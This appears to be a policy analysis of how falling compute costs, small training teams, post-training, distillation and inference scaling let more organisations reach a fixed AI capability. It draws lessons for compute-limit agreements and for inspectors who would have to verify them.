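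Suppose some capability costs $1 billion when the largest developer first reaches it, and the cost then falls 4.5-fold a year, as in the top row of the table. A company with $10 million to spend can train such a model after 3.1 years, and a university group with $100,000 after 6.2 years. If the cost falls 15-fold a year, the waits are 1.7 and 3.4 years. In general the wait is

log(ratio of the two budgets) / log(yearly fall in cost).

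By the time the $10 million company can afford the capability, the largest developer's $1 billion buys a hundred times as much compute as the company has. Any capability that needs this extra compute will therefore appear first at the largest developer and then spread slowly to others. A government that watches a handful of developers would see most dangerous capabilities before anyone else could reproduce them, and would have until then to prepare.

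Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use that time to test models, share what they find and build defences. They admit that this could fail. A developer may not notice a dangerous capability before releasing the model. Some threats also favour the attacker. For example, a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. And large spenders may not be the first to reach some capabilities. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

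The model rests on three simplifying assumptions that do not hold in practice: that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and chips, and that actors can use only AI models they have trained themselves.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so each year's new capabilities start out 3.5 times as expensive as the previous year's. A follower with a fixed budget therefore has to wait longer each year to afford the new capabilities. The wait grows by 10 months a year if the cost of reaching a given capability falls 4.5-fold annually, and by about five and a half months if it falls 15-fold. Leaders also keep some of their best methods secret, which lengthens the wait further.

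Falling costs let more organisations train their own models, but those that only want to use a capability may never need to, because they can use other people's models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level has fallen fivefold to tenfold a year at the frontier. However, a developer that sells access can refuse a customer, unless it has published the model's parameters.

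In an essay prompted by DeepSeek's success, Epoch AI argues that we should expect leading developers to spend more as training gets more efficient, because a better method makes a large run more profitable. Over the past decade, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods improved quickly. Epoch AI distinguishes methods that mostly help followers, such as distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model), from methods that also help at the largest scale, such as DeepSeek-V3's changes to the network. It acknowledges that the pattern could break, as it did for computing equipment, which grew to about 1% of the American economy by 2000, then shrank as a share once most buyers had what they needed.

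The essay does not discuss how this spending affects everybody else. The largest developers and the university group rent from the same limited supply of chips. SemiAnalysis found that the big AI companies were renewing the contracts on their H100 clusters and also taking the shorter contracts that smaller customers use. So the performance effect can weaken the access effect for a while by making large runs so attractive that rents rise, which is roughly what happened in early 2026.

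### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

In the working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argue that large spenders will eventually lose most of their advantage. A "meek" model is one trained on a small, fixed budget. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper in its research brief *AI* (2026).

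They compare two developers who both start with $1,000. One increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, and the other never spends more. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. Each model's loss, the error in its predictions, follows a scaling law of roughly this form:

L = E + A·C^(−α).

A model's error is E + A·C^(−α), where C is effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods), E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants. The gap in error between the meek model and the rich one is therefore A times the difference between their values of C^(−α). However fast the rich developer's compute grows, the gap can't exceed the meek model's removable error, which shrinks towards zero as chips and methods improve.

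Suppose effective compute per dollar grows fourfold a year, as the brief's figures for algorithms and Moore's law imply, and take α = 0.15 for illustration. The gap widens for about three and a half years and peaks at 24% of the removable error that both models had at the start. It falls to 11% after ten years and 1.5% after twenty, even though the rich developer is by then spending more than 100 billion times as much.

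Both sides accept the access effect, but they disagree about whether a hundred times more compute still gives an advantage that matters. Pilz and colleagues assume by default that it does. They say that if returns to compute diminish quickly, the field may behave as though performance had hit a ceiling, with followers slowly catching up. The MIT researchers think returns diminish that quickly.

Whether developers with less compute catch up with those with more depends a good deal on what one measures. The gap in loss must close, because loss has a floor. But in the Rosetta Stone study's formula, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer with a hundred times more compute stays ahead by the same amount forever, and one whose spending keeps growing moves further ahead. Both can be true, since a tiny difference in loss near the floor could separate a model that can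 do some difficult task from one that can't.

The MIT brief acknowledges much of this. Scores on an ordinary benchmark may converge only because none can exceed 100%. Small differences can decide contests between adversaries. Models trained on synthetic data might acquire skills beyond those of the people they imitate, and then the scaling law may no longer describe what matters. The brief calls its data on commercial models suggestive but still sparse.

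Frontier AI capabilities show no sign yet of levelling off. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. But frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a steady rise in score is already a form of diminishing returns. On this evidence, the large spenders will probably stay ahead for some years, and *Meek Models* is more convincing about the distant future than about the next five years.

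The dispute matters less for an agreement about one fixed capability, which spreads either way, than for what happens afterwards. If leaders stay well ahead, their models might help to defend against people who have just reached that capability. If they don't, governments lose that protection and, the MIT researchers suggest, may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as hardware.

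### From a cost to a number of organisations

Very few organisations can spend $1 billion on a training run, and a great many can spend $10,000. Between these extremes, we can make the simple assumption that the number able to spend at least C dollars is proportional to C^(−a), where a larger exponent a means the number grows faster as the cost falls. If the cost falls sixfold, the number of organisations that can afford it is multiplied by 6^a, which is about 2.4 when a is 0.5 and 6 when a is 1.

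The difference compounds. If ten organisations can afford the capability at first and its cost falls sixfold each year, after three years about 150 could afford it when a is 0.5 and more than 2,000 when a is 1. The exponent a therefore matters about as much as the rate of algorithmic progress, which has received far more attention.

To estimate a directly, one would count the organisations able to pay at two price levels and compute

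a = log(N₁/N₂) / log(C₂/C₁),

where N₁ actors can afford C₁ and N₂ can afford the higher price C₂. If 40 organisations could afford $10 million and 12 could afford $100 million, to take invented numbers, a would be 0.52. Counting the models that developers have trained above some compute line is easier, but it answers a different question. One developer may have trained a dozen of them. An oil company or a finance ministry with the money and no interest in training a model wouldn't appear in the count, although it could decide to start.

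The distribution of chips gives a rough indirect estimate. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power OpenAI has disclosed. The sales figures behind Epoch's price-performance trend imply that manufacturers sold about 22 million H100-equivalents from 2023 to 2025, so OpenAI had access to roughly 8% of them. Epoch thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

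This is hard to reconcile with a low value of a. If compute follows the same rule as spending and a is 0.5, the second-largest user has a quarter as much compute as the largest, the third has a ninth, and the top five together hold 89% of all compute. The top five hold less than half only if a is above roughly 0.77. If the five best-equipped frontier developers are also the five largest users of compute, Epoch's judgement suggests that a is 0.8 or more.

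The largest users of AI chips may not all be frontier developers. A company that runs a huge advertising system could use more chips than some frontier developers do, in which case the top five users hold a larger share and *a* is lower. The pattern among the largest users also may not hold among mid-sized firms, and organisations may not all put the same fraction of their chips into a single run. A range of 0.5 to 1 for *a* still seems right for planning, with the upper half somewhat more likely.

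If a is 0.8, a cost that falls 4.5-fold a year multiplies the number of capable organisations by 3.3 each year, and a 15-fold fall multiplies it by almost 9. Rising costs reduce the number by the same rule. For values of a between 0.5 and 1, the rise in rents between October 2025 and March 2026 would by itself have priced out 15% to 28% of the organisations that could previously afford a given run.

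Chips are not scarce enough to limit the spread for long. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could perform 10^25 FLOP in under five hours. All the chips sold from 2023 to 2025 could in principle support more than 6,000 three-month runs of that size at once. Nearly all of those chips are already used for other work, but each run would need only a few thousand of them, a small share of the total.

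### Costs beyond the final run

Each of these prices covers one successful run, but a project must also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, about 600 times the price of a 10^25 run. Much of that money may have gone on serving customers, so the figure does not show how much experiments cost. An organisation that follows the frontier should also need fewer experiments than one that leads it, because it can copy published methods.

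Rental contracts can add to the bill, because most of the market trades in contracts of six months or longer. An organisation that wants its model in three months needs 3,250 H100s. If it has to rent them for a full year at $2.35 per chip per hour, it pays $67 million, four times the price of the run. It can use the remaining nine months for experiments or sublet the chips, as SemiAnalysis says some renters do. If it instead rents 800 chips and waits a year for the model, it pays the basic $16.5 million, typically a quarter of it in advance.

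These other costs also slow the growth in the number of capable organisations. Imagine a project that spends $16.5 million on the final run, $33 million on experiments and failed runs, and $20 million on salaries and data, or $69.5 million in total. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the cost of compute falls 15-fold in a year, the cost of the whole project falls only threefold, to $23.3 million. With a at 0.8, the number of organisations that can afford it grows by a factor of 2.4, compared with almost 9 if compute were the only cost. If compute gets 15 times cheaper again the next year, the project still costs $20.2 million, and the number of organisations grows by only 12%. By then almost the whole budget goes on salaries and data, so cheaper compute hardly helps unless a team can also manage with fewer engineers.

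## How many people, with which skills, does training take at each scale?

Once compute is cheap, the spread of a capability depends largely on how many engineers it takes to train the model and what they need to know. For an agreement meant to cover everyone able to reach a capability, the smallest team that could do the job matters more than the number of contributors a developer lists. That team is smaller than the long published lists suggest, because they record whom a company employed and chose to credit.

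The skills required depend mostly on how many chips have to work together. In three months, at 40% of peak speed, a server with eight H100s performs about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A hundred H100s perform about 3 × 10^23, a thousand about 3 × 10^24, and ten thousand about 3 × 10^25.

### One server

Training on one server takes little engineering because fast links already connect its chips and the hardware seldom breaks. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* assumes one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, so a server with eight H100s would have one every eight or nine months.

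Most of the work goes into data, and much of it used to be tedious. When Meta built OPT-175B, an open counterpart to GPT-3, its researchers had to clean the training text themselves. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes one popular collection as full of duplicates. The researchers kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which shrank that dataset by 66%, and left out several sources that seemed to make training unstable. A beginner can now download the result of similar work. Hugging Face's *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner* lists free collections that include 50 billion tokens of mathematics and educational code in 15 programming languages.

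Designs and settings are free as well. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on the company's own small models, advises starting from a proven design and testing every change. Established developers also start from proven designs, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. But a beginner still has to learn to judge which tests to run. For example, scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text. One person can learn this judgement by experimenting on a single server, and Josephson's tests of training methods took a team of only five.

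### Tens to hundreds of chips

Larger models do not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. Training also needs memory for much else, so engineers have to split the work. They can give each group of chips a copy of the model and different data, put successive layers of the network on different chips, or divide single layers between chips. Large runs combine these methods, and a poor combination leaves expensive hardware idle.

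Free software now does most of the work of splitting training across chips. Hugging Face compares four packages, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which has 93,000 lines of core code and a warning that beginners will find it hard, and TorchTitan, which has 7,000 lines. Hugging Face has also published a free manual on splitting training, based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

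People are also starting to learn this skill in courses. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), from an August course at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is aimed at people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model at scale. It provides three code repositories and explains enough about splitting a model across processors for them to launch a run. Supercomputer staff are a large, related profession, and most of them have never worked on anything that an AI agreement would restrict.

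Downloaded software still goes wrong, particularly on new hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, which were then new. Some standard tools did not yet support the chips. Training speed fell by 22% when the developers went from 16 servers to 60, until they changed how they split the model. Correcting a mismatch between number formats then made training 13.7% faster. Problems also led Hugging Face to restart training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, after 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens. A team without anyone who could find such faults would probably still get a model, but training would cost more and take longer.

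Hardware faults become routine too. BLOOM's training run, on 384 chips, lost one or two chips a week, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The chips work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all, and the run has to resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched. The developers of Salamandra, a family of models trained on a brand-new cluster, requeued each interrupted job by hand, although *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the cluster's scheduler can easily do part of this. At this scale, somebody has to be on call, but recovery is not yet a full-time job.

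### Thousands of chips

*TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta that a job on 1,024 chips fails every 7.9 hours on average, or about three times a day. When Meta trained OPT-175B around the end of 2021, on 992 A100s (the generation before the H100), engineers did much of the recovery from failures themselves.

Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts in two months and the replacement of over 100 servers. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They also had to step in when the model's error suddenly rose, going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with smaller training steps. They once tried a different optimiser, but progress stalled and they switched back.

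The on-call engineers left a 114-page logbook. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the run, estimates that the job was making progress only 52–59% of the time. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* notes that constant monitoring also let the engineers see that an early full-scale attempt had major problems, and they abandoned it for a new one.

Software has since taken over most of the restarting. As late as 2024, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* found that existing frameworks could not recover by themselves, so developers usually restarted jobs by hand. By August 2026, the Argonne course included automatic restarts, which larger runs need. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteRobust, a system from TikTok's owner ByteDance, recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 hidden ones in three months on 9,600 chips. That is almost 500 a day,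 yet the chips spent 97% of the time on useful training.

Meta checks the health of its servers every five minutes and passes the results to the software that schedules jobs. Somebody has to build such a system or fit an existing one to the cluster. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* points out that this is easier for Meta, which runs its own facilities, than for a laboratory that depends on an outside supplier. A developer that rents doesn't need to employ people to replace broken chips, but the remaining work is harder because its software experts and the hardware experts work for different companies.

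### Tens of thousands of chips

At this scale, networking becomes a separate specialism. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta cluster of 24,000 chips, of which the largest Llama 3 model used up to 16,000. The cluster has eight pods of 3,072 chips each. Chips within a pod can all communicate at full speed, but the links between pods have only a seventh of the capacity that full speed would require. Meta's engineers therefore arranged the model so that the chips exchanging the most data were close together. They also modified Nvidia's communication library and changed how traffic spreads across the cables.

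Some faults at this scale are hard to notice. A single slow chip can hold up thousands of others while appearing to work normally. Chips may also produce wrong numbers without any error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate that this happened every week or two while Google trained Gemini. When all of Meta's chips paused together, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts. A trial run of a model this large is too expensive, so Meta's researchers trained small models, using up to 10^22 FLOP each, and predicted the large model's test scores from them.

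All this engineering greatly reduced the work of keeping the run going. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, only three of which needed significant manual intervention. Per chip per day, these interventions happened about 1/170 as often as manual restarts did for OPT-175B. The comparison is a little unfair, since a manual restart may take less work than what Meta calls significant intervention, but the reduction is clearly very large.

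Even designing, building and running the cluster may not take a large staff. Saladi and Bray (2023), in *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research and Supporting Large-Scale Model Training*, say that a small team spread over several places did this for an earlier Meta cluster of 16,000 chips. "Small" is their word, and by Meta's standards it could still mean dozens of people. A developer that rents a finished cluster of this size gets the network along with the chips.

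Large evaluation and post-training teams also appear at about this scale, though the number of chips has little to do with it. For Llama 3, Meta had a separate team prepare the pre-training data and gave it strong incentives to keep test questions out. Only a few researchers who weren't involved in developing the model could run the human evaluations. Post-training used millions of instructions and preference judgements from people, and further work added images, video and speech. A company needs most of this work to sell a general product, but a group that wanted one dangerous capability could skip a lot of it.

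### What contributor lists show

The contributor counts for the six largest teams in the table come from Scher and colleagues. The Llama 3 paper does list 559 names, but two of them appear twice. The figure of 12 people for SmolLM3 is a guess. In a discussion thread that kashifr started about the playbook, a reader assumed that its co-authors were the engineers who built the model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Credited people |
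|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10^23 | 12 |
| OPT-175B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 199 |
| Qwen3 | 6 × 10^24 | 177 |
| Llama 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 559 |
| Kimi K2 | | 168 |
| GPT-5 | | 470 |
| Gemini 1.5 | | 1,135 |

Some of the compute figures are rough calculations. The SmolLM3 figure uses the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. The Llama 3 figure multiplies the 30.84 million chip-hours that Josephson gives for the largest version by the speed Meta reports. The Qwen3 figure assumes that the largest model was trained on as much text as the small one that took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and that compute rises in proportion to the parameters used for each token. The developers of the last three models have not published a total. Anthropic and xAI are not included because they disclose too little about who worked on their models, as Scher and his colleagues note.

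These lists include many people whom a minimal project would not need. Meta lists 236 core contributors to Llama 3, who each worked on it for at least two thirds of the project, and 323 other contributors, who each worked on it for between a fifth and two thirds. If they all worked full time while they were on the project, their combined effort equals that of 222 to 451 people working from start to finish. They also produced a family of models, including the experiments with speech and video, so the largest text model on its own would have taken fewer people.

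The lists also leave out people whose work the models required. Meta's list covers people at Meta, not the Nvidia engineers who designed the chips, the Arista engineers who built the network switches, or the outside developers who wrote the open software. The paper also thanks well over a hundred people for their help without listing them as contributors. OPT-175B ran in Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft employees maintained its hardware, but none of them are among the 19 authors.

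How an inspectorate should treat these omissions depends on what it wants to know. A new project may need a public software package, but it can use the package without asking its author or adding to its own staff. Every run also needs cloud technicians. They may see signs of a secret project, which makes them useful witnesses even if they could not train a model themselves.

### The fewest people who could do it

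The most direct estimate comes from Hugging Face, whose engineers think that pre-training a model like Llama 3 today probably takes only two or three people with enough compute, plus a few more for each addition such as post-training or images. They do not say whether they mean the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, or the largest, with 405 billion. The estimate is easy to believe for the smallest model. Two or three people might also be able to start the run for the largest, but I would be very surprised if they could prepare, debug and supervise it for months.

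Real teams have been larger, though not by much at the lower scales. A forum poster in *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* counted nine people in the OPT-175B logbook, about half the number of authors. They manually did much of what software does today. If the guess of 12 people for SmolLM3 is right, Hugging Face used several times its own minimum, but some of those people may have worked mainly on data, post-training or the guide.

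A rough guess from these cases is that the smallest workable team has one or two people for a single server, three to six for tens or hundreds of chips, ten to twenty for thousands, and perhaps fifty for tens of thousands. This assumes that the team has trained models before, rents a working cluster, uses public data and software, and wants a text model rather than a product. The last number is the least certain because no developer has tried to train at that scale with as few people as possible.

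A lack of experience is harder to make up for than a lack of people. In an interview that Scher and colleagues cite, David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, guessed that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a hugely expensive frontier project. His guess applies to the frontier, where a mistake can waste a fortune and nobody has published a working method. A team repeating what others did two years earlier can tolerate more mistakes.

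For such a team, lack of skill mostly makes training more expensive. If its chips do useful work 55% of the time, as OPT-175B's did, instead of 90%, it pays about 1.6 times as much for the same run. Experiments can cost far more. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that they sometimes take ten times the resources of the final run. Hugging Face thinks that teams learn mainly by training models, and that those who train one every quarter improve much faster than those who train one a year. Cheaper compute therefore helps teams gain skill by letting them train more often, and makes it easier to afford the waste when they lack it.

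### How headcount varies with compute

Suppose that the number of people H grows with training compute C as

H = k·C^b,

where k is a constant. Fitting this to the five models in the table with compute figures gives b = 0.76, so ten times more compute goes with almost six times more people. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.1, and even that is too generous, because it treats the five models as a random sample with comparable staff counts. They are neither. The two small counts cover the authors of a paper and of a guide, while the three large ones cover much of a company's work on a family of models. With only DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, b falls to 0.44, and ten times more compute goes with fewer than three times more people.

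Other cases fit badly. BLOOM was about the same size as OPT-175B, but Hugging Face says that dozens of people worked on it for a year. GPT-5 credits fewer than half as many people as the older Gemini 1.5. Companies with more money for chips also have more money for staff, so part of the relationship may reflect budgets rather than what training requires. The guesses above for the smallest teams imply a b of about 0.5, and a range of 0.4 to 0.8 seems reasonable for planning, though it is a rough estimate and not a measurement.

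With a b of 0.5, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a capability cuts the team to about a third. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today takes about 3,250 H100s running for three months. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the same three-month run needs 325 chips after one year, 33 after two and three or four after three. At that point the job fits on a single server, and one or two people might manage it. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the run still needs about 120 chips after three years, and somebody who can split a model across them. Either way, the experts in huge networks, who work for a few companies and would be fairly easy to find, are among the first people a project can do without.

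## Can a small team reach the threshold without training a model from scratch?

A team that starts from somebody else's trained model avoids the cost of pre-training and much of the work. It can train that model a little further, train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, or leave the parameters unchanged and spend more compute on each answer. Each method can add a lot of capability for little money. Whether that is enough to reach a fixed capability threshold depends mostly on how close the starting model was.

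### Counting the gain as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for these gains. If a model trained with compute C is improved, and ordinary training would have needed compute C′ to reach its new test score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and arithmetic, so the gain is more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the compute of the original training.

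| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
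| Writing 100 answers and submitting the best-rated | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

If catch-up progress cuts compute requirements tenfold each year, a tenfold gain from post-training equals about a year of that progress. Multiplying the two could count some gains twice, because estimates of catch-up progress come from comparing finished models, which already include whatever post-training their developers did.

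Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, do not have high confidence in any single estimate, and left out the cost of labour. Most of the gains are also narrow. The training that taught InstructGPT to follow instructions improved that skill as much as increasing pre-training compute more than 3,900-fold would have, but it did not improve results on many other language tests. Extra pre-training, by contrast, tends to improve most skills at once. This narrowness is a serious drawback for a company selling a general assistant, but much less of one for a group that wants a single dangerous skill.

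### Post-training

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model questions with good answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more likely, so somebody has to write or collect the answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs only the questions and a program that can mark the results, so it suits mathematics and coding best.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, and its researchers explain the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the first version, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward r for being correct and in the right format, then compared it with the rest of its group:

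A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, A is +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the starting model can solve some of the time.

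R1-Zero generated more than 5 million answers during training. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and nobody had to write solutions for it to copy. R1 needed somewhat more human work, including thousands of example conversations that made its reasoning easier to read.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips (H100s with slower connections, made for export to China), and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 5% of the $5.6 million that V3 cost to train, according to the estimate in *LLMs4All* (2025).

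At 40% of peak speed, the chips that trained R1 would have performed about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning usually runs slower because the model spends much of the time generating answers, so the figure may be closer to 10^23, the draft agreement's limit on post-training. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would allow to go undeclared, would need more than a year to do the same work. R1's 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, also would not fit in the sixteen chips' combined memory.

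Smaller models cost far less to improve. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $16 at the March 2026 rental price. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 57%, a gain of nine problems out of 30, and its score on MATH-500, an easier test, rose from 84% to 93%. The $16 excludes the work of choosing the 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000.

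Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that DeepScaleR, which applied reinforcement learning to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 3,800 hours on A100 chips and cost about $4,500. They argue that even this is much more than necessary, because reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose better among options it already had.

To test this, the researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. The two versions preferred a different next token at only 1–4% of positions, and the trained version's choice was almost always among the original model's top five. When the researchers corrected the original model at just those positions, it matched the trained version's score exactly. The small number of corrections is more informative than the matching score, because two models that agree on every token write the same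 text.

Akgül and colleagues then built a method that trains a model only at the points where its next step is uncertain. The method uses tens of problems, a few hundred attempts generated by the model, and minutes on one chip. It matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests at roughly a thousandth of the cost.

If Akgül and colleagues are right, cheap post-training brings out what a model can already nearly do but won't take a small team far beyond that. DeepSeek's researchers, by contrast, describe new reasoning strategies emerging from the process. The evidence from Akgül and colleagues covers only mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so their conclusion may not hold for the largest training runs. Even if they are right, the practical gain is large, because a model that solves a problem reliably is much more useful than one that solves it occasionally.

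R1's budget is also a poor guide to what leading developers now spend. A chart xAI presented at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, about twice R1's share. Leading developers seldom publish such figures, so the size of their 2026 runs is uncertain. A small team can afford to repeat what DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, but it probably can't afford the training runs that leading developers do today.

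### Distillation

s1 is a case of distillation as well as fine-tuning, because it was trained on worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. A strong reasoning model can write out every step for any question a team picks, while a web page may give only the answer. A weaker model trained on these steps avoids most of the trial and error that makes reinforcement learning compute-intensive. DeepSeek also distilled its own R1 model into several smaller ones that anyone can download.

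A follower learns even faster if it has access to the probability that the stronger model gives each possible next token. Akgül and colleagues added trainable parameters, less than 0.5% of the total, to each original model. They trained these on 100 problems to imitate the probabilities of the version that had gone through reinforcement learning. The resulting models matched the reinforcement-learning versions on two mathematics tests. This was an easy case because the teacher and student were nearly the same model.

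A team that distills a stronger model cannot start until that model exists and somebody gives the team access to it. The model's developer can refuse customers, hide the reasoning steps, look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, or keep its best model to itself. But it cannot recall answers that somebody has already published as a dataset, and it cannot control who distills an open-weight model. The distilled model also tends to be slightly weaker than the original. The Gemini model whose outputs were used to train s1 scored 60% on the same AIME problems, three points more than s1.

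A follower might escape this dependence by using its own model as the teacher. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains how this worked for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its network suggested moves, and a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look further ahead and find better moves than the network could alone. The developers trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, then repeated the process many times, each time searching with the improved network.

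Go has a clear winner, so every game gave the program feedback on whether it was improving. Mathematics and programming offer similar feedback. Feedback comes far more slowly for skills that must be tested in laboratory experiments, and a small team would probably still need a stronger teacher model for those.

### Inference scaling

A team can also get more out of a model without changing it. The simplest way is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

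1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The team then needs a way to identify the right answer. For code, a program can run the tests. Otherwise, the team can take the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting fails when most attempts share the same mistake, and more attempts don't help if the model never solves the problem.

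Longer reasoning puts the extra compute into a single attempt, so the model can check its work and try another approach. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training because longer answers were more often correct. The s1 paper got a similar effect by keeping its model from finishing too early, which added seven points to the model's AIME score.

Orchestration combines several models, or several copies of one, in a larger system. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one such system, which Johan Land built alone as an independent researcher. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

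Land's system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Eight treat the grids as text, ten treat them as images, and eleven write a program that performs the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Google's Gemini 3 makes seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. If the first eight attempts agree, the system stops early to save money. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read the full reasoning behind every attempt and rank their top two answers. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the system submits the two answers with the most points as its guesses.

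Land's official result, announced on 3 February 2026, was 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle, the best on the verified leaderboard. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72, and one setting of the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90. Land gained 20 percentage points over a single GPT-5.2 for about 20 times the price. Land's system cost about $4,700 for all 120 puzzles.

On the public puzzles, where Land could inspect every answer, at least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 test grids. The system solved 128, and a simple vote would have solved about 120. In one case, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, and the judges still picked the only correct attempt. But on 21 grids all 29 attempts failed, often because the puzzle needed a long chain of dependent steps.

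The work took Land several months in the autumn of 2025, and AI tools helped with both the design and the code. Google took the lead nine days after his result came out and about two months after he submitted the system. On 12 February it announced an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, its specialised reasoning mode, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. The upgrade's verified score was 84.6%, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a single model, later scored 77.1% at $0.96 a puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, which was slightly better than Land's system at about a fortieth of the price.

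Other systems overtook Land's, but his would still have crossed a fixed threshold, so being overtaken matters much less here than in a race for the best score. His case suggests that one skilled person, by paying much more for each answer, can reach a level of capability weeks or months before the laboratories offer it cheaply.

This is only one case, and Land ran the official test once, with a system he had tuned on similar puzzles. The system also scored 94.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, which he had not used in development, but he has no evidence that the approach works outside such puzzles.

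### What remains of limits on training compute

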